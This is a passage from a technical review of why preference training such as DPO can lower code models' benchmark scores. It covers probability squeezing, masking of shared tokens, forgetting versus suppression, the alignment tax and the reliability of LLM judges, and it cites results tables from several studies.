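Ren and Sutherland checked the prediction with small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from chat datasets. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. They also added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the lost probability had moved to tokens that were already the most likely.

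They also varied the amount of SFT before DPO, using zero, one or ten passes through the chosen answers. The longer the SFT, the faster the probabilities fell once DPO began. They attribute this to SFT concentrating probability on fewer tokens and making the rejected answer less likely, both of which strengthen the squeeze. This is the most direct evidence that earlier SFT makes DPO more disruptive, but the experiment used chat data and measured probabilities, not answer quality. SFT also raises the chosen answer's starting probability, so a faster fall may not end at a lower value.

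In a second experiment, which did measure answer quality, Ren and Sutherland trained two copies of Qwen1.5 1.8B. One had the usual SFT on chosen answers. The other had SFT on both chosen and rejected answers, so that the rejected answers would be more likely when DPO later pushed against them. ChatGPT, as the judge, preferred the second copy's answers 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after four passes of it. Claude preferred them 60% of the time after the same four passes. Applying this method to code would mean first training a model to imitate failing programs.

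*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon and traces it to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss is sharply curved. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability.

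Easy negatives don't always hurt code, however. Ettinger and colleagues got their best LiveCodeBench results from pairs whose rejected answers came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. These pairs should have been among the worst if squeezing were harmful whenever the rejected answer is unlikely.

Squeezing also can't easily explain a lower score under greedy decoding. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, the most likely token stays the most likely, so greedy decoding would still produce the same program. Squeezing should mainly make samples less varied, which reduces pass@k. For a greedy score to fall, a different token must become the most likely at some point in the program, as happened in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

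### Masking the shared tokens

If the penalty on shared text causes harm, removing it should raise scores. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of similar programs. GPT-4o wrote a program and tests for each task, then repaired the program until it passed. The repaired version became the chosen answer and an earlier failing version the rejected one, which gave about 59,000 pairs. IterPref's loss includes the whole chosen program but only the lines of the rejected program that the repair changed.

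The table shows the results for CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model. Scores are pass@1 in percent with greedy decoding, and the average covers HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

| Training | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 77.7 |
| SFT on the chosen programs | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| Plain DPO | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| DPO with masking for half of each batch | 83.5 | 77.6 |
| DPO with masking, but one or two lines around each change left in | 83.5 | 76.4 |
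| DPO with full masking | 89.6 | 82.2 |

The chosen programs were clearly useful, because SFT on them raised the average by about three points, but plain DPO with the same programs lowered it by two. Penalising even one or two of the unchanged lines again removed the whole benefit of masking. These results are the best evidence that penalising shared code can make an instruction-tuned model worse at programming.

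Masking only the rejected program also trains the model to imitate the beginning of the correct one. In plain DPO, the beginning that the two programs share cancels out, but masking it on the rejected side leaves only the upward push on the chosen side. SFT alone achieved about 70% of IterPref's gain for CodeQwen1.5 and about 90% for the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, so much of that gain may come from imitation.

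Another test supports the same conclusion. When Wu and colleagues masked the unchanged lines in both programs, the model lost its basic ability to write code. They argue that this happened because the model needs to learn from complete programs.

Adding an SFT term to DPO, an approach known as RPO, did not help. DeepSeek-Coder 7B Instruct's HumanEval score fell from 75.6% to 69.5% with DPO alone and to 65.2% with RPO. Keeping up the chosen answer's probability, as Pal and colleagues suggested, was therefore not enough to prevent the drop on these preference pairs.

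Less similar pairs can also cause losses. Wu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Coder on pairs made with the Code-Optimise method, in which GPT-4o writes the passing and failing programs separately. Its HumanEval score fell to 64.6%, lower than with plain DPO on the near-identical pairs.

### Weighting or isolating the difference

Focused-DPO keeps the whole chosen program in the loss, doubles the weight of the part that differs from the rejected program, and drops the penalty on the ending they share. Zhang and colleagues first checked how much the differing part matters. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct the shared beginning of a program, added either the correct or the faulty middle, and let it write the rest. The programs passed 90% of the time with the correct middle and 3% with the faulty one. The presence of the shared ending had almost no correlation with passing (0.08, where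 1 would be perfect).

Despite its earlier preference training, this model also showed little preference between the correct and the faulty middle. So a model can predict most of a program with near certainty and still show little preference between correct and faulty code at the point that determines whether the program works.

Ren and colleagues built preference pairs that differed in only one block of code. They took 5,000 programming problems with reference solutions, removed one block at a time, such as a loop or an `if` statement, and had the model fill each gap five times. They then used tests to find a passing and a failing version of the block, and computed the loss only on that block. The next table compares HumanEval scores, in percent, for plain DPO and the three variants.

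| Variant | Model | Before | Plain DPO | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (IterPref) | DeepSeek-Coder 7B Instruct | 75.6 | 69.5 | 76.2 |
| Masking (IterPref) | CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.6 |
| Weighting (Focused-DPO) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, pretrained | 47.6 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Weighting (Focused-DPO) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, pretrained | 83.5 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| Weighting (Focused-DPO) | Magicoder 6.7B | 73.2 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
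| Weighting (Focused-DPO) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B Instruct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| Weighting (Focused-DPO) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 91.5 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Middle segment | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B Instruct | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Middle segment | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B Instruct | 84.1 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| Middle segment | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.9 |

The variant beat plain DPO in all ten comparisons. Most of the differences are too small to trust on their own, but their consistency suggests that plain DPO makes poor use of pairs whose two responses are mostly the same.

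The gains are weaker evidence that the shared ending is the cause. When Zhang and colleagues restored the penalty on that ending for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct, HumanEval stayed at 92.7% and HumanEval+ fell from 87.8% to 86.6%, a loss of two problems. Besides changing the loss, the middle-segment method gets more pairs out of each problem and presents short blocks before long ones, and either change could help.

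Each row also comes from researchers testing their own method. When Ren and colleagues compared Focused-DPO with their own method, they found it had almost no advantage over plain DPO. Its HumanEval score was 1.8 points lower than plain DPO's for the 1.5B model, 1.2 higher for the 3B model and 0.6 higher for the 7B model.

Plain DPO lowered scores only in the *IterPref* rows. In those experiments GPT-4o wrote both programs in every pair, while in the others the models wrote their own. This fits the prediction that training against text the model was unlikely to produce does more harm. But the higher learning rate in *IterPref* may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues trained their 7B models at twice the rate used by Zhang and colleagues and ten times that used by Ren and colleagues, and Ren and Sutherland's analysis predicts that larger steps strengthen the squeeze.

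### Does this explain the difference between the pathways?

Wu and colleagues' RPO experiments allow a rough comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on the same preference pairs. The scores are percentages for RPO without masking.

| Model | HumanEval: before | After | MBPP: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B, pretrained | 46.3 | 53.0 | 66.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, pretrained | 61.6 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 70.9 |
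| DeepSeek-Coder 7B Instruct | 75.6 | 65.2 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat | 83.5 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 80.2 |

On HumanEval, both pretrained models improved and both tuned ones got worse, which clearly fits the pathway pattern. The MBPP results were the reverse. The pretrained models also trained for five passes and the tuned ones for two. In the pathway study, too, the preference step lowered instruction-tuned models' scores on HumanEval and raised them on MBPP. A general fall in the probability of correct code would more likely have lowered scores on both benchmarks.

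Results from two studies don't suggest that earlier SFT makes the penalty on shared tokens more harmful. If it did, removing the penalty should help instruction-tuned models most. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Focused-DPO beat plain DPO on HumanEval by an average of 3.4 points for the three tuned models and 3.3 for the two pretrained ones. Adding masking to RPO raised Wu and colleagues' average over all their benchmarks by 6.3 points for each tuned model and about 13 for each pretrained one, though the pretrained models probably gained more from the extra imitation.

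According to Ren and Sutherland's account, the SFT just before DPO in the 2026 study should have strengthened the squeeze in both pathways, so only the developer's earlier instruction tuning could have made it worse in one than in the other.

Sivapiran and Uddin don't report probabilities for the chosen answers, so their paper doesn't show whether displacement occurred. Their BoNBoN results offer an indirect test, because BoNBoN's SFT term should counteract displacement. If displacement had caused the losses, the instruction-tuned models should have done better with BoNBoN than with DPO. On HumanEval they did worse, averaging 61.8% with BoNBoN and 63.7% with DPO. But BoNBoN also differs from DPO in other ways, and RPO's failure in *IterPref* shows that an SFT term doesn't always help. A direct test would measure the log-probabilities of the chosen programs before and after DPO for both versions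 of each model, and check whether the programs that became more likely instead still pass the tests.

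## Does alignment overwrite abilities the model already had?

Fine-tuning can make a code model lose abilities it had before, and the losses can begin before any preference training. Instruction tuning alone makes most code models worse at filling gaps in existing code. In the pathway study, the instruction-tuned models lost 1.7 points on average across EvoEval's categories during the added round of SFT, and DPO caused no further loss. DPO's loss function can't explain the earlier drop, so forgetting is a serious candidate explanation. Sivapiran and Uddin's argument against forgetting doesn't hold up, but we also can't tell from their scores whether the models lost abilities or only stopped using them.

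### Forgetting and suppression

A model may score lower after alignment because an ability has been suppressed rather than forgotten, meaning the model still has the ability but no longer uses it when given the same prompt. For example, a model that has learned to surround every program with explanation may fail a test that expects only code, and a prompt that asks for code alone may restore its score.

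Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2023 that old abilities are suppressed rather than overwritten. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument: a language model contains a mixture of ways to respond, and forgetting happens when it uses the wrong one for the task. A carefully chosen prompt can then bring the old ability back. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) adds evidence for this view. Training on random labels stopped models from answering correctly, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could still recover the correct answers.

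Forgetting can also follow suppression in the same training run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the other rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppression grew with the inverse of the learning rate and the time to forgetting with the inverse of its square, so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. If code models behave the same way, a short round of fine-tuning should mostly suppress abilities.

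### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" is the loss of other abilities when developers train a model on preferences. OpenAI's researchers described it in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, and Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how it develops. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA 3B, then repeatedly trained it on its best-rated answers to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

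The remedy that worked best was to average the weights from before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the instruction-tuned model, $\theta$ is the aligned one and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. For a given loss of reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights. On two of three benchmarks, it even beat mixing pretraining data back into training. The tests did not include programming.

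### What instruction tuning costs a code model

In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding loss in code models the "instruction-tuning tax". They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on infilling and completion tasks. In infilling, the model gets the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. In completion, it continues a program from a function header and a description. The table shows scores before and after instruction tuning, in percent.

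| Model | SAFIM, infilling | ClassEval, infilling | ClassEval, completion | BigCodeBench, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 37.9 → 48.7 | 26.2 → 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 35.9 → 58.3 | 39.7 → 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 36.1 → 63.6 | 51.8 → 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.8 → 59.6 | 54.6 → 59.9 |
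| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 30.3 → 36.6 | 27.2 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 47.5 → 57.8 | 38.5 → 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 56.6 → 60.4 | 47.0 → 49.4 |

Infilling got worse in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and completion improved in all 14. Chang and colleagues also ran McNemar's test on the individual problems. On SAFIM, which has 17,720 problems in four programming languages, the loss was significant for every model except the smallest Qwen, whose small gain was not. On ClassEval infilling, the two larger DeepSeek models had no significant loss. The smallest Qwen even improved on a third infilling benchmark, made from HumanEval, from 43.4% to 61.9%. (For two of the DeepSeek models, the published results on that benchmark contradict each other. The 1.3B model's score falls from 62.0% to 24.1%, yet the paired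 counts have its instruction-tuned version solving 55 more problems than the pretrained one.)

Comparing results problem by problem shows more losses than the average scores do. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's SAFIM score fell by only 1.6 points after instruction tuning. But the tuned model failed 2,144 of the problems the pretrained model had solved, or about a quarter, and solved 1,868 that the pretrained model had failed.

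Much of this looks like suppression. DeepSeek-Coder 33B fell by 53 points on SAFIM and by less than half a point on ClassEval infilling, which is hard to explain if it had lost the ability to fill gaps. Chang and colleagues also sampled DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's failed answers on SAFIM and found that the share with extra or redundant code rose from 10% to 58% after instruction tuning. Such a model may generate the correct missing lines but fail because it keeps writing after them.

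To track the change during training, Chang and colleagues tuned the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on growing shares of two public instruction datasets. The model scored 81.7% on HumanEval after training on the first 5% of the first dataset, and the same after training on all of both. On SAFIM, the version trained on 40% of the second dataset scored 37.4%, well below the pretrained model's 48.0%, but the version trained on 80% of it scored 50.9%. If tuning steadily erased the ability, the version with more training should have scored lower.

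How much ability the model loses also depends on the instruction data. Its BigCodeBench completion score fell from 39.7% to 27.9% after tuning on these public datasets, while the developers' own tuning had raised it to 46.5%.

The pathway study didn't test infilling, so this loss can't directly explain its results. But it means that an instruction-tuned model may already have lost some abilities, or stopped using them, before preference training starts.

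### Which problems got harder in the pathway study?

EvoEval's seven categories give the most detailed view of what changed during alignment. The "combined" category merges existing problems into new ones, and the "verbose" and "concise" categories reword HumanEval problems. The table shows pass@1 in percent for two of the instruction-tuned models.

| Category | Code Llama 7B: start | SFT | DPO | DeepSeek-Coder 7B: start | SFT | DPO |
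|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 10 | 11 | 14 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Creative | 17 | 17 | 21 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Subtle | 35 | 37 | 34 | 64 | 69 | 66 |
| Combined | 11 | 6 | 7 | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| Tool use | 41 | 37 | 36 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Verbose | 34 | 34 | 32 | 63 | 66 | 67 |
| Concise | 36 | 35 | 31 | 68 | 62 | 66 |

Code Llama improved on difficult and creative problems and got worse on verbose and concise ones, which Sivapiran and Uddin describe as a trade-off within the model. Forgetting would produce this kind of pattern, but the changes are small. The first five categories have 100 problems each, so each of the two gains amounts to four problems. By Wang's rule of thumb, none of Code Llama's changes is significant.

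DeepSeek-Coder's loss on combined problems is larger, at about 2.4 standard errors, and is the biggest drop among 35 comparisons of an instruction-tuned model before and after DPO. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one change this large nearly half the time.

The totals for all five models are somewhat better evidence. The instruction-tuned versions solved 103 of 500 combined problems at the start, 90 after SFT and 87 after DPO, while the pretrained versions solved 40, then 50, then 53. Across all seven categories, the instruction-tuned models averaged 44.7% at the start, 43.0% after SFT and 43.2% after DPO, while the pretrained models averaged 27.4%, 29.4% and 29.9%. The extra SFT therefore helped the pretrained models and hurt the instruction-tuned ones, although Llama 3 contributed much of both changes.

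### Sivapiran and Uddin's argument against forgetting

Sivapiran and Uddin consider whether a second round of SFT might make instruction-tuned models forget. They reject this explanation because some scores also fell during SFT in the pretrained-to-aligned pathway, and they conclude that such models are incompatible with alignment. They add that models whose scores held steady through SFT generally did well afterward.

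Losses in both pathways don't rule out forgetting, because a pretrained code model can already write programs, and training on a narrow set of answers can damage that skill whether or not instruction tuning came first. The sizes of the losses matter more than whether any occurred. On EvoEval, the average change during SFT was positive for one group and negative for the other. Pretrained models also have more to gain from SFT, since it teaches them to answer requests, and that gain can hide a loss elsewhere.

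"Incompatibility with alignment" is also an odd explanation for a drop that came before preference training. It restates the poor result without giving a mechanism. The last observation fits forgetting equally well, because if some models forget easily, those that stay stable during SFT should also stay stable during DPO.

To support the claim that SFT on preference data reduces forgetting, Sivapiran and Uddin cite Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. Luo, Yang and colleagues trained models on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension along the way. The study included no preference data or programming, and its main finding was that fine-tuning caused forgetting in all the models tested.

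Luo and colleagues found that earlier instruction tuning protected the model in only one of two comparisons. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the pretrained LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca, its instruction-tuned version, fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. In reading comprehension, the pretrained BLOOM 7.1B fell from 38.3% to 31.6%, while BLOOMZ, its tuned version, fell further, from 48.8% to 33.1%. They attribute BLOOMZ's larger drop to its higher starting score.

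Mixing 10,000 general instruction examples into the writing tasks also reduced forgetting. But the protection came from the variety of those examples, and the SFT data in the pathway study contained only programming answers.

### Why training on the model's own samples forgets less

A model can learn a task in many ways, and some change it much more than others. Suppose it writes correct program A 50% of the time, a different correct program B 10% of the time, and faulty programs otherwise. RL with a pass/fail reward can reach a perfect pass rate by eliminating the faulty programs and keeping A and B in their old proportions. SFT on a dataset that always gives B as the answer also reaches a perfect pass rate, but it eliminates A, the model's most common solution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model is 0.51 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

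Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under idealised conditions RL with such a reward converges to the successful model closest to the starting one. To test whether this closeness limits forgetting, they trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use and measured its average score on six other benchmarks, including HumanEval. RL left the average nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered it as the new skill improved. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In that smaller experiment, SFT on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the algorithm.

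They also compared four methods of training on science questions, including one that uses preference pairs. Two methods used fresh samples from the current model, one with a penalty on wrong answers and one without, and both caused little forgetting. The other two, SFT and SimPO, used fixed answers from other models. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so adding rejected answers didn't protect the model. A reference model might have helped, but they did not test DPO.

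Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain why RL avoided the loss.

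They also ran SFT on correct answers that each model had written before training, which resembles the SFT step in the pathway study. This still caused heavy forgetting. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct lost 14.0 points on other tasks after this SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.5 after RL. The likely reason is that a fixed set of samples stops being on-policy as soon as the model changes, and SFT keeps raising their probability after the model has learned the task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting.

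So even if the models in the pathway study trained on their own answers, that would not have protected them from forgetting during SFT. But the comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues measured losses on tasks other than the one they trained on, whereas Sivapiran and Uddin trained and tested on programming. Forgetting would lower a HumanEval score only if the model lost some programming skills while practising others.

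Later experiments have made the advantage of on-policy data less certain. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy training for models that learn from a teacher's token probabilities. The learning rate mattered most, and at equal learning rates off-policy training caused less forgetting in nearly every comparison. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) suggests why on-policy sampling may not be enough to limit forgetting in such training. Sampling determines which outputs get feedback, but the model still learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which can move it further from the starting model than the task requires.

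### How well does distance predict forgetting?

*TMS* (2026) proves a limit on how much a score can change. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the average runs over the test prompts. A model that has barely moved on those prompts can't have forgotten much. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model can move a long way by swapping one correct program for another.

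In practice the limit is too loose to be useful. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the limit allows any change, and a 100-token program reaches 0.5 with an average of only 0.005 per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found values of up to 0.3 per token in most of its fine-tuning runs on grade-school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores did fall as the divergence grew, though less for larger models.

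Other measurements show a weaker link between forgetting and distance from the starting model. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT run and an on-policy run ended almost equally far from the starting model by another measure of distance, but the SFT run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the on-policy run 95%. Distance is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it isn't enough to establish it.

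### Tests that would identify forgetting

A first check is to find the problems a model solved before alignment and failed afterward. One attempt per problem at each stage isn't enough, because a model that passes a problem half the time will pass the first attempt and fail the second in a quarter of cases, even with no training in between. With many samples per problem, a fall from a pass rate near 100% to one near zero would be clear evidence of a change. Yue and colleagues did something close to this when they listed programming problems that a model could solve before RL but not after.

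Prompting can test whether alignment suppressed an ability or made the model forget it. If a worked example, the opening lines of the function, or a stricter instruction about the output format restores the pass rate from before alignment, the model still had the ability. Failure is weaker evidence of forgetting, because another prompt might have worked.

Averaging the weights from before and after alignment is a second test, and it needs no further training. It is less able to distinguish an ability the aligned model lost from one it still has but doesn't show, because bringing back part of the starting model could restore a lost ability. But it would show whether the model can keep the gains without the losses. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 is the obvious candidate, since its CODAL score rose after alignment while its HumanEval score fell. If some mixture of the old and new weights kept most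 of the gain and undid most of the loss, the model didn't have to give up correct code to write better-rated answers.

Finally, if alignment overwrites existing abilities, models that end up further from the starting model should lose more of them, across checkpoints and learning rates. Sivapiran and Uddin don't report these distances, so their results can't show whether this happens.

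## Do the preferences reward what the benchmarks measure?

Preference training can work as intended without raising a code benchmark score, because the preference pairs may favor readable or well-explained programs while the benchmark counts only programs that pass its tests. This mismatch explains much of what happened after general preference training, where tests played little part in choosing the better answer. It explains less in the pathway study, which used tests to decide which functional answers were better. That study's evidence that non-functional alignment works more reliably is weak for instruction-tuned models, since only Llama 3 gained clearly and the judge that measured the gain is easily swayed.

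### What can a label teach about correctness?

A pair directly teaches a model to write correct programs only if one answer passes, the other fails, and the label favours the one that passes. Let $m$ be the share of pairs with one passing and one failing program, and $q$ the chance that the label favours the passing one. At the first DPO step every pair has the same weight, and swapping the two answers reverses the pair's push on the model. The net push towards passing programs is therefore roughly proportional to

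$$m\,(2q-1)$$

Pairing a passing answer with a failing one makes $m$ equal to 1, and reliable tests put $q$ close to 1. If a model judges the answers instead, $q$ depends on how well it can tell whether code works. Labels that are right 60% of the time give only a fifth of the push that perfect labels would, and labels that are wrong more often than right push the model towards failing programs. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a judge that doesn't understand the code's syntax may rely on features such as style. Giving judge models tools such as web search and code execution made their judgments more accurate in many cases, but not all.

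People's preferences depend partly on whether the code works. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that a score combining correctness and instruction following predicts human preference much better than either alone. Researchers can also ask people only about style, as in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), where 73 annotators compared Python solutions that differed along one axis, such as the number of comments. If both programs work, $m$ is 0, and the label gives no direct information about correctness.

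### Tasks with and without a verifiable best answer

Yin and colleagues argue that the type of preference determines which training method works best. Some preferences can be fully met, such as passing every test, having no known vulnerabilities, or having no code smells, which are signs of poor design that a checking tool can detect. For these, they expected SFT to be enough and DPO afterwards to add little or do harm. Efficiency, low complexity and conciseness have no end point, because someone may still find a faster or shorter program. For these, they expected SFT followed by DPO to do best, since DPO might take the model beyond its training examples.

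They illustrate the argument with three possible answers that start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the first answer has a probability of 1. The DPO loss can reach zero with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the first answer less likely and the third, which was not in the pair, more likely. That is bad if only the first answer is correct, but good if the third is a faster program. The example shows that DPO allows this outcome but not that it is typical. When Yin and colleagues tracked probabilities during DPO on efficiency pairs, even programs more efficient than the chosen ones became less likely.

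They used APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. They set aside 500 for testing and built between 3,145 and 9,077 pairs for each of the six preferences. They trained six models: Llama 3.2 1B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B, and Magicoder 6.7B. Each model wrote five programs per test problem.

The table shows averages over the six models, in percent. The first four columns of figures give the share of problems for which at least one program passed all the tests and met the preference. The last two give the share of passing programs that met the preference.

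| Preference | Start | DPO alone | SFT | SFT then DPO | Of passing programs: SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 16.0 | – | – |
| No code smells | 10.8 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| Low complexity | 4.8 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 92.6 | 96.0 |

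The correctness results fit the hypothesis. Adding DPO after SFT lowered the scores of five of the six models and left the other unchanged. The average loss was one point, or about five problems, so no single result is strong evidence.

The other half of the hypothesis has weaker support. DPO after SFT raised the share of passing programs that were efficient or concise, but the share of problems with an efficient passing program fell slightly. In the clearest case, Magicoder, the efficient share of passing programs rose from 83.7% to 85.3%, while the share of problems solved efficiently fell from 21.0% to 18.4%. The most likely reason is that fewer programs passed, which Yin and colleagues suggest for the complexity task. Both programs in each efficiency pair were correct, so the labels did not favour correct programs over incorrect ones.

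On a separate security benchmark, the average share of secure programs rose from 73.0% to 86.8% with SFT and then to 87.0% with DPO. These gains are harder to assess because Yin and colleagues don't report how many of the secure programs also worked. A program can avoid a vulnerability by leaving out the feature that would have contained it, so correctness may have fallen as security rose.

They also propose a combined method, Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), with the loss

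$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Training begins mostly as SFT if the preferred answers are unlikely, and shifts towards DPO as they become more likely. An instruction-tuned model that already gives those tokens a typical probability of 0.9 would get a loss that is 90% DPO from the start.

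Yin and colleagues conclude that APO consistently matches or surpasses the other strategies, but their scores are more mixed. APO averaged 13.4% on efficiency, better than both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, but 15.5% on correctness, worse than both. Its main practical advantage over the two-stage method is faster training, which took 219 minutes on the correctness task instead of 344.

### Is non-functional alignment more reliable?

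Sivapiran and Uddin recommend starting with non-functional goals because they found alignment more predictable there, reporting success rates of 60% for non-functional tasks and 20% for functional ones. Their CODAL scores for instruction-tuned models don't support this. Across five models, five dimensions and two alignment methods, the score rose from its starting value in 24 of 50 comparisons and fell in 26. Llama 3 improved in all ten of its comparisons, but the other four models improved in only 14 of 40. Apart from Code Llama, whose scores are suspect, none of those four models' averages moved by more than 0.11 points.

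It is also unclear what the non-functional pairs rewarded, because Sivapiran and Uddin don't explain how they decided which of two answers was more readable or better explained. They say only that they applied "similar modifications" to the pipeline that produced the functional pairs. If they again chose answers that passed their tests over answers that failed, the readability pairs mainly taught the model to prefer working code.

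They also don't make clear whether they ran both kinds of test on the same aligned model. If they trained a separate model on each dataset, Llama 3's lower HumanEval score and higher CODAL score don't show a trade-off within one model, and the HumanEval score fell after training on preference pairs labelled by tests.

### How good was the judge?

Sivapiran and Uddin chose GPT-3.5 as the CODAL judge after comparing three models' ratings with a human annotator's on 200 problems, 40 for each dimension. They counted two ratings as agreeing if they differed by at most one, two or three points on the ten-point scale. The table shows the weighted kappa for each tolerance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

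| Judge | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The three-point tolerance is generous, because a 6 and a 9 count as agreement. Simple kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random would be within three points of each other 58% of the time. GPT-3.5 and the annotator were that close 85% of the time, which gives a simple kappa of about 0.64, almost the same as the weighted figure.

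Random errors in individual ratings mostly cancel out over 500 answers, but a consistent bias doesn't. That bias does the most harm when preference training increases whatever the judge overrates.

Weyssow and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings with those of two human raters on 20 problems per dimension, with a tolerance of two points. On readability, its kappas with the two raters were 0.83 and 0.91. On instruction following they were 0.29 and 0.32, although the two people agreed with each other at 0.57. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 gained most on instruction following, so its largest gain depends on the judge's least reliable ratings.

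GPT-3.5's ratings also depended little on whether programs worked. When Weyssow and colleagues used it to rate HumanEval+ solutions for correctness and usefulness, it gave similar ratings to solutions that passed the tests and those that failed. GPT-4 rated the passing solutions clearly higher.

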